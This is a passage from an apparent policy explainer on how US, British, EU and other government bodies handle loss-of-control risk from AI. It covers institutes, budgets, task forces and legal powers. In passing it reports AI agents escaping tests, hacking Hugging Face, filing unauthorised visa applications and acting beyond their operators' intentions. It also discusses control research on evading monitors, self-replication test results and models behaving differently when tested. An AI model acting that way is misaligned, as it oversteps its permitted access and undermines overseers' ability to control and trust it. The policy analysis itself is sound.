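Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the four principles echoed the committee's report. They do on transparency and independent checks, but the committee had also identified a lack of legal powers over companies, which the principles leave unresolved. Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention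 was needed.

The best argument for starting with the G20 is that most of the leading developers are American, so a British law might lead them to release their models elsewhere. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Lake, who also wants binding rules at home, agrees that AI crosses national borders. But the EU and California did not wait for a treaty, and both regulate companies that do business there, including those based elsewhere. Burnham may also find it harder to persuade other governments to impose binding rules on their companies while Britain relies on requests.

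## Which parts of the United States government work on it?

Several federal bodies do work relevant to existential risk from AI, but none has a specific power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The main one that tests models is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It relies on companies agreeing to the tests, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

### From AI Safety Institute to "Super Intelligence" centre

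The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and its initial budget was $10 million.

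Two Biden-era documents explicitly addressed loss of control. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and its definition of those models mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception. A national security memorandum a year later required the institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models. Trump revoked the executive order on the day he returned to office.

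In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that national security had for too long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test whether AI systems can help people with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It also began assessing foreign AI systems.

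In his announcement, Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and did not mention loss of control. That wording favours work on misuse, because an evaluator can show that a model gives useful advice on a pathogen but can test only some of the steps towards a loss of control. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 demonstrated a few of those steps.

The change had some support among people who worry about AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on evaluating models and on the risks of both domestic and foreign ones. He said lawmakers now had to make sure the centre had enough resources and authority.

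The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The administration uses the term for AI of any kind, so the new name doesn't mean that the centre specialises in AI far beyond human ability.

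NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial systems. This wording does not meet the test set out at the start, because it neither names the danger nor plainly describes it, though a generous reader could take "securing" to include preventing loss of control.

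### What the centre tests

The institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed the models' biological and cyber capabilities and how well the models could develop software and AI. The ability to develop AI is relevant to loss of control because models that can do AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer check it properly.

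In 2025 the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. The evaluation was useful technical work, and it also suited an administration that wanted evidence of weaknesses in Chinese AI.

By June 2026 the centre also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These cover joint research and testing before and after release. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. Together, the agreements let the centre examine models from most of the leading American developers, but any company can legally withdraw.

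The public has learned little from this access lately. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre has still published some guidance, including *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. NIST announced it under the new name, so it must date from after the September order. The subject is well chosen, because the Hugging Face hack began inside a test. But companies can ignore guidance, and it doesn't show anyone outside government whether a particular model is dangerous.

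### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

The Associated Press reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends. The institute started with the same sum in 2024, when it had agreements with fewer companies and AI agents could do far less. The Associated Press calls the division "tiny" and mentions departures, but doesn't give the number of staff.

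Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). That article was published on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the government's main testers of AI had only a part-time, temporary head in the following months.

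The administration has meanwhile brought the centre closer to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarises an article by the news site The Information, three of the centre's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

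A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some outsiders think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Either could happen, but as long as the centre publishes no evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether one has been changed.

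A commerce secretary can rename or redirect the centre because no statute fixes its tasks. A bill from Obernolte would set those tasks in law and authorise funding. It passed the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The White House accord

In early August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, the White House met AI companies to discuss a safety framework. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the meeting was supposed to lead to more government control over AI development, so that nobody would release a system that could cause significant damage. The agreement Trump announced on 29 September relied instead on what he called "tremendous self-policing".

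Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising internal controls and outside audits. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

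These promises come closer to addressing loss of control than the centre's mandate does, because an agent that hacks another company on its own initiative is not working as intended. But Trump calls the accord only "morally binding", and his administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and can limit what the auditors see.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, could still give the accord some legal force because it can take action against companies that deceive the public. If a company advertised that it followed the accord while ignoring it, the FTC could argue that this was deceptive. But such a case would punish the false claim only after the fact, and a company could avoid one by promising less.

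Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, described a different problem to the Associated Press. He asked what role government testing plays if the government encourages companies to hire their own evaluators. A sensible answer would be that the government tests what private auditors can't, such as knowledge of weapons that depends on classified information. The administration has not explained its own answer.

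### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is involved as an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

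Trump said the force would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Extinction and loss of control do not appear in this description.

According to press reports, the force's charter also covers biological threats and dangers to water, energy, transport and finance. The force must report to Trump on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. The charter presents excessive regulation as a danger in its own right, though a report can fairly consider both the harm AI might do and the drawbacks of preventing it. All of the officials who will weigh the two work for a president who has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

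*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the 120-day period. Its report would then be due on 12 February 2027. Other accounts count from Trump's announcement, which would make it due on 1 February.

At the same meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers for a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest the task force's published plans come to addressing loss of control. The advisers could interpret it as a question about whether people can still correct or shut down the most capable models, or about who pays when an AI agent causes damage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, leads the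 study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

The force also set up three committees. Michael's committee handles reporting and response, and is working out how AI companies should warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Kupor's handles critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's handles law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate group on implementing the accord.

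The force had its first case almost immediately. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. The force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

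They had no rule to back up that warning. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account. But its charter raises the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government, and Clayton said two days after the meeting that the force was considering mandatory reporting. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, so the force could model a recommendation on that requirement.

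Democrats in Congress doubted that the force would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protection or only good publicity. By early December it had set up committees, issued a warning and commissioned a study. That is not unreasonable for a body less than halfway through its 120 days, but its recommendations will bind nobody unless Trump or Congress acts on them.

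### Falling behind China as the greater danger

The administration defends its light rules mainly by citing competition. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says America is in a race it intends to win, and argues that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

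The argument is roughly that somebody will build much more powerful AI whatever the United States does. If China builds it first, its government could gain a military advantage that America can't easily reverse, and could spread its own technology and standards. American rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so they would put the United States at a disadvantage without removing the danger. On this view, a strict safety law could even make the world less safe.

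Critics accept part of this but object that it treats the danger as if it depended on who owns the system. Ownership matters greatly for misuse, where one government could hold a new weapon, but much less for loss of control, because a system that nobody can correct could be equally dangerous in California or Beijing. A race may also give both sides a reason to skip tests, and the administration has itself agreed to hold talks on AI with China.

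The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with its argument. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the chip in question, the H200.

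Supporters of such sales argue that it is better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than to build up a rival supplier. This may be true of the chip market, but computing power is one of the main limits on how fast China can advance. An administration that considered China's progress the greatest danger would have strong reasons to withhold that computing power. In November the Commerce Department did move to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

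The two sides disagree most about how close China is and whether it would keep an agreement to slow down. If China is far behind, the United States can give up some of its lead to work on safety. If China is only months behind and would cheat, a slowdown by American companies alone would achieve little. In public, the administration assumes something close to the second situation without presenting the evidence.

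### Prosecutors and consumer protection

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created by memorandum on 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate criminal and civil cases. The memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, fraudsters and companies. It also directs the task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

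Federal prosecutors have real power over companies, unlike the Commerce Department's centre, but it is less clear whether they could use it after a company lost control of an AI system. Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." However, the main federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, and a company whose AI agent broke into a computer against its wishes could deny intent. Civil claims for negligence might work better, though victims usually bring those.

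ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force also took over the staff and open matters of an earlier one. The department had created the earlier task force in January to challenge state AI laws. If the new one continues this work, the Justice Department could challenge in court the only laws in the country that require companies to plan for catastrophic risk.

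The FTC has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so it can't have been a response to that incident. The FTC can demand internal documents and testimony, so its inquiry could reveal more than the centre's voluntary tests. The FTC used similar powers in September 2025 to ask seven companies how they protect children who talk to companion chatbots.

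But the FTC's legal task is to prevent unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act if it found a company lying about its safety tests. If a company honestly told its customers that its next model might escape human control, the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model was an unfair practice, and no court has settled whether that argument would succeed.

### Intelligence, defence and energy

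American intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. They can draw on secret information about foreign weapons programmes and hackers, which civilian testers often can't see. Clayton's appointment makes a larger role likely. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, warned in the Associated Press article that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside questions about consumers and civil rights.

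The Defense Department has the clearest written rule on keeping control of AI, but it covers only the department's own systems. Its ethical principles, adopted in 2020, require that its engineers be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a research programme on understanding and controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The plan's main reason was that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. The research could also help with loss of control, because a method that reveals why a model failed to follow an instruction would be useful for both purposes.

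The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, whose nuclear weapons scientists can judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear bomb. In November 2024, the department joined a group that the Safety Institute set up to test models for national security risks. The department's largest AI project, however, is the Genesis Mission, which brings together the laboratories, companies and 15 federal agencies to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The mission's published aims do not include preventing a loss of control over AI.

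### The report that the State Department commissioned

The federal government has paid for at least one study whose central argument was about extinction. The State Department commissioned it in 2022 from Gladstone AI, a small American firm that advises government on AI. The firm spoke to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research, and published *Defense in Depth: An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI* in March 2024.

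The report distinguished the use of AI as a weapon from loss of control over it, and said that in the worst case advanced AI could pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It recommended a new federal agency that would license companies to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. It also suggested that publishing the inner workings of such models might have to become a crime.

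Gladstone asked some technical staff at leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%. No such incident happened, which counts somewhat against an estimate of 20% but can't refute one of 4%. The sample was also informal.

The report carried a disclaimer saying that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the government, though headlines at the time often treated it as the department's own conclusion. Some officials in 2022 did take the question seriously enough to pay for a study, but Congress never created the agency the report proposed.

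In October 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts, issued a statement entitled "On AI and Existential Risk", listed in NAIAC (2025). NAIAC summarises its legal mandate as giving advice on competitiveness, AI science, the workforce and governance, so the committee chose to address existential risk under a general remit.

### What the written mandates contain

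The Department of Homeland Security appears to be the only federal department with a statutory duty that covers human extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires its secretary, together with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, to assess catastrophic and existential risks, including those from emerging technologies. The think tank RAND carried out the assessment for them.

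| Body | Extinction or loss of control in its mandate | Technical work on models | Power over AI companies | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (Commerce) | No | Yes | None, testing is voluntary | $10 million a year |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not in Trump's description; "model control" is a study topic | No | None of its own | 120 days and its members' agencies |
| Justice Department task force | No | No | Investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits | Staff from existing divisions |
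| Federal Trade Commission | No | No | Can demand documents and sue | Existing staff |
| Defense Department | Control of its own systems | Yes | Mainly through contracts | Large, but mostly for other purposes |
| Homeland Security | Extinction, in a duty to assess risks | Commissioned a study | None on this subject | Depends on Congress |

No federal body has a written mandate to prevent AI companies from losing control of their models, although the centre and the Pentagon both do technical work that would help. The 2023 executive order came closer, since it mentioned models evading human control and required companies to report their tests. One president created that reporting requirement and another removed it within fifteen months. Most of the present arrangements also rest on orders, charters and agreements, which the administration can change by itself more easily than it could undo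 a statute.

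## Which other governments and international bodies work on it?

Outside the United States, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office do the most government work relevant to existential risk from AI. The institute has the money and engineers to test the most capable models, but it can't force companies to give it access. The AI Office has that power and can fine companies that refuse, though it has fewer specialists to examine what it gets. Most other national institutes have neither the British institute's resources nor the AI Office's legal powers, and international bodies mainly write reports and hold talks.

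### How Britain's institute began

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. At the Bletchley summit in November, ministers turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on crime and threats to national security, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name four months later, but the British one openly kept loss of control among its subjects. In March 2025 its paper *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed "developers losing control of highly intelligent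 AI systems" alongside large-scale misuse. In May the Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, in which it promised technical solutions as well as assessments of risk. The trade association techUK (2025) described meaningful human control over AI systems as a crucial area of the Institute's work.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the technology department and moved the Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says the Cabinet Office will also lead on getting the civil service to use AI. A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office will set overall strategy and "unlock the opportunities" of the technology. The Institute is now closer to the prime minister, but its parent department has a reason to dislike test results that make AI look unsafe. The department also has good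 reason to want to learn about problems early, because it is about to rely on AI itself.

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. A Bloomberg article carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has recruited well despite paying less than private companies.

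On 24 October the government promised the Institute another £120 million, and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is nearly twice the Institute's annual budget, but the yearly increase will be much smaller if the government spreads it over several years.

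### Its research on loss of control

The AI Security Institute says its official mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is too general to pass the first of the four tests for a government body, which is whether its mandate names the danger. The Institute's research programme is much more specific, and three of its areas deal directly with loss of control.

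Alignment researchers study how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Control researchers assume that the systems may not, and look for ways to oversee them anyway. For example, a developer could have a second model check each step an agent takes and block suspicious ones. Researchers would then test whether the agent can evade the check. The third area, autonomy, covers whether models can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them.

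Tests of autonomy indicate how close AI systems are to a dangerous capability. Alignment research is meant to prevent systems from having goals that would lead them to misuse it, and control research provides a fallback if alignment fails. The Institute also studies how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, which is only part of how people could gradually lose influence to AI.

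The AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a grant programme that it says had raised £27 million by February 2026, when new partners joined. Those partners included OpenAI, whose models the Institute tests. Paying into the fund does not give OpenAI control over the test results, but it does make the Institute more dependent on the industry's goodwill.

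In December 2025 the Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes figures relevant to loss of control. Models' success rate in the Institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The rise shows that one obstacle to self-replication is shrinking. It doesn't show that a model could copy itself onto the open internet and survive there, because the tests covered separate steps, such as obtaining computing power, in a closed environment.

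### What its tests have found

By spring 2026 the Institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the technology department that then housed it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies can fix these before criminals find them, which is useful even to people who don't believe AI could cause extinction.

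The Institute's most worrying 2026 results concern hacking. In May it reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend, according to Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). At that rate, the length grows a little more than fivefold in a year. Because these results come from a government body, ministers can't easily dismiss them as an AI company's marketing.

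The AI Security Institute also compared closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This limits what testing can achieve. If the Institute discovers a dangerous ability in a new closed model, the government may have about half a year to prepare before an open model has it too, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

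Such tests are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. An evaluator who fails to get a model to do something may not have tried the right approach, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Testing can also create risks. Narayan told Parliament that the Institute was among the organisations that reported agents acting beyond their operators' intentions in summer 2026.

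### Access before release

The Institute examines models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, which usually let it test a model before public release. No law requires a company to keep its agreement. The British government has little other influence over these companies, since the leading developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American group.

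Reports in September 2026 showed that access also depended on the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report of 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the Institute so that American agencies could test them first. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard.

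The Institute already lacked access to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee earlier that month that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Mint took this as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request. But Business Standard reports that earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company may have been obeying an older restriction. De Zoete also said that the Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that covers every new model, unless American agencies had finished testing Astra first.

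By 12 October the Institute had regained at least some access. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) announced that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. It adds that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies everywhere outside the United States, whereas the other accounts describe a request to two companies about British testers.

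Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is also the time between Politico's report and a Telegraph article of 11 October announcing that access was back, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. The reason for the interruption matters more than its length. Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

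A British law could require any company that wants to sell its models in Britain to give the Institute access to them. This would protect the Institute if a company decided to withdraw access. It would help less if the US government ordered the company to refuse, because the company would then have to break one country's law or leave the British market. The law would also have to cover models that companies use only inside their own laboratories, many of which are in California.

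Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the Institute should rely less on privileged access to AI models. It could help private British evaluators grow, using Inspect, the free testing software it developed, which several other national institutes already use. It could also set the standards that evaluators must meet before they test AI for power stations or hospitals. They concede that ministers would have to widen its remit for this, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. The plan has some appeal, but private evaluators need access to the models as much as the Institute does. The Institute exists mainly to help the British government learn about the most dangerous models, and the government would learn less if the Institute did fewer tests before release.

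### The letter of November 2026

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed the letter on loss of control that Burnham quoted to MPs on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The four-page letter is dated 29 November (AI Security Institute (2026)). According to the most detailed press summary, from the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the warning is based largely on how much of their own research AI companies now leave to AI.

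In August 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays every day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Anthropic has not yet recorded AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

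The letter's reasoning applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. Any mistakes those systems miss can affect the next generation of models, which will do still more of the work. According to The Straits Times, the letter says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

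The directors cautioned that they don't know when progress will speed up or by how much. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are also the companies' own estimates. A company that tells investors how much work its AI does may be tempted to overstate it, so the 26% is less reliable than the results of the Institute's own tests. Still, even a much smaller share would be a large increase in six months.

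The letter also identifies a weakness in the Institute's main method, which is to test models shortly before release. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. A test just before release comes too late if the model has spent those months helping to build its successor.

As a remedy, the Institute proposes voluntary industry standards on monitoring advanced models, managing risk and being open about automated research. Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they stay within their own limits. The Prime Minister's Office has promised that the Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and has offered its expertise to other countries. A future regulator could base its requirements on a good standard,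 but companies can ignore it until a legislature adopts it.

Ministers have also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the amendments would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. If they apply to AI developers as well as organisations that use AI, they could create Britain's first legal duty on these risks.

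### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to oversee general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and has more than 125 staff, many of whom work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the law. One unit specialises in AI safety. It identifies systemic risks from the most capable models, develops ways to evaluate them, and considers how companies could reduce the risks.

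The Office has also paid for outside expertise. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks from general-purpose models, including one specifically for loss of control. Others covered the remaining three risks that signatories of the EU's code of practice must always assess.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models through the Office, and it can take progressively stronger steps:

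1. The Office can start a "structured dialogue", in which it asks the developer for explanations informally.
2. The Commission can formally request documents and information. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.
3. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.
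4. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk, and can ultimately have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market.

If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can alert the Office. This lets people outside the Commission prompt an investigation, though the Commission decides whether to act.

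The AI Office can legally require companies to give it access to their models, whereas Britain's institute has to request it. If Anthropic sold a model in the EU and refused to let the Office examine it, the Commission could fine the company. Of the bodies described so far, the Office does best on the third test, the power to compel companies. It also does reasonably well on the first, because the code of practice it uses to judge compliance lists loss of control.

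Its powers have gaps, however. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. More importantly, the Act mainly applies to models that companies place on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only inside an American laboratory, which is the situation that worries the British institute most. Officials could also hesitate to withdraw a popular model, even when the evidence is strong, because doing so would harm the European firms that depend on it. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

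### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations similar to the British institute, often set up with British help. Some are new offices with their own budgets, while others are little more than a name for cooperation between existing laboratories. The table leaves out the American centre.

| Country | Started | Host | Resources | How founding or official documents describe the danger |
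|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The agency's staff, with help from other ministries and agencies | Its 2024 evaluation guide covers harmful output, privacy and security, not loss of control |
| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, which predates the institute | Research priorities agreed at a 2025 conference in Singapore include loss of control |
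| South Korea | 2024 | A state research institute under the science ministry | Planned for about 30 staff | Its launch announcement named potential loss of control |
| Canada | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Mentions systems that could hamper human oversight |
| India | 2025 | Electronics and information technology ministry | Relies on a network of universities and research institutes | National guidelines of 2025 list loss of control |
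| France | 2025 | Prime minister's office and economy ministry | No separate legal body; uses four existing organisations | Systemic risks to national security |
| China | 2025 | None; an association of research institutions | Its members' staff | National safety framework discusses loss of human control |
| Australia | 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms |

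None of these bodies can by itself force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2026 gives the science ministry some power over developers. It requires developers of the most computationally intensive systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The fines are very small for large AI companies, but Korea has both a testing institute and a legal duty on developers. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties for developers.

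The budgets are also modest. Canada's institute receives an average of C$10 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's budget. That can pay for useful academic research, but the institute would struggle to test every important new model. A small institute doesn't need to if a larger one shares its results, which is one reason these bodies cooperate.

China's AI Safety and Development Association differs most from the others. Leading universities and laboratories formed it in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, with government approval, to give China a counterpart to foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can represent Chinese experts abroad and organise research, but it does not have power over companies. That power lies chiefly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which already makes companies register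 and assess many public AI services before launch. In its reviews, the regulator pays close attention to political content and social stability, and much less to whether a model could resist human control.

Official Chinese documents discuss loss of control more openly than American ones have since 2025. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese regulators would do if a company built a dangerous system, but they make it harder to argue that China would refuse to discuss the subject.

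### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China did not take part. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" from this name too.

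The new name accurately describes most of its work. Members compare how they test models and have run joint exercises, for example on AI agents and on how models behave in different languages. This is valuable because if Canadian and Japanese officials trust a British test, they don't each need access to the model, and a developer can't choose the country with the easiest test. Inspect helps by letting several institutes run the same test on the same software.

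The network can only decide how its members work together. It has no treaty and can't give orders to companies or require members to share what they find. The White House's request in September showed that membership guarantees little, since the United States and Britain are both members. Any member can keep a model from the others if it considers this a matter of national security.

### The United Nations

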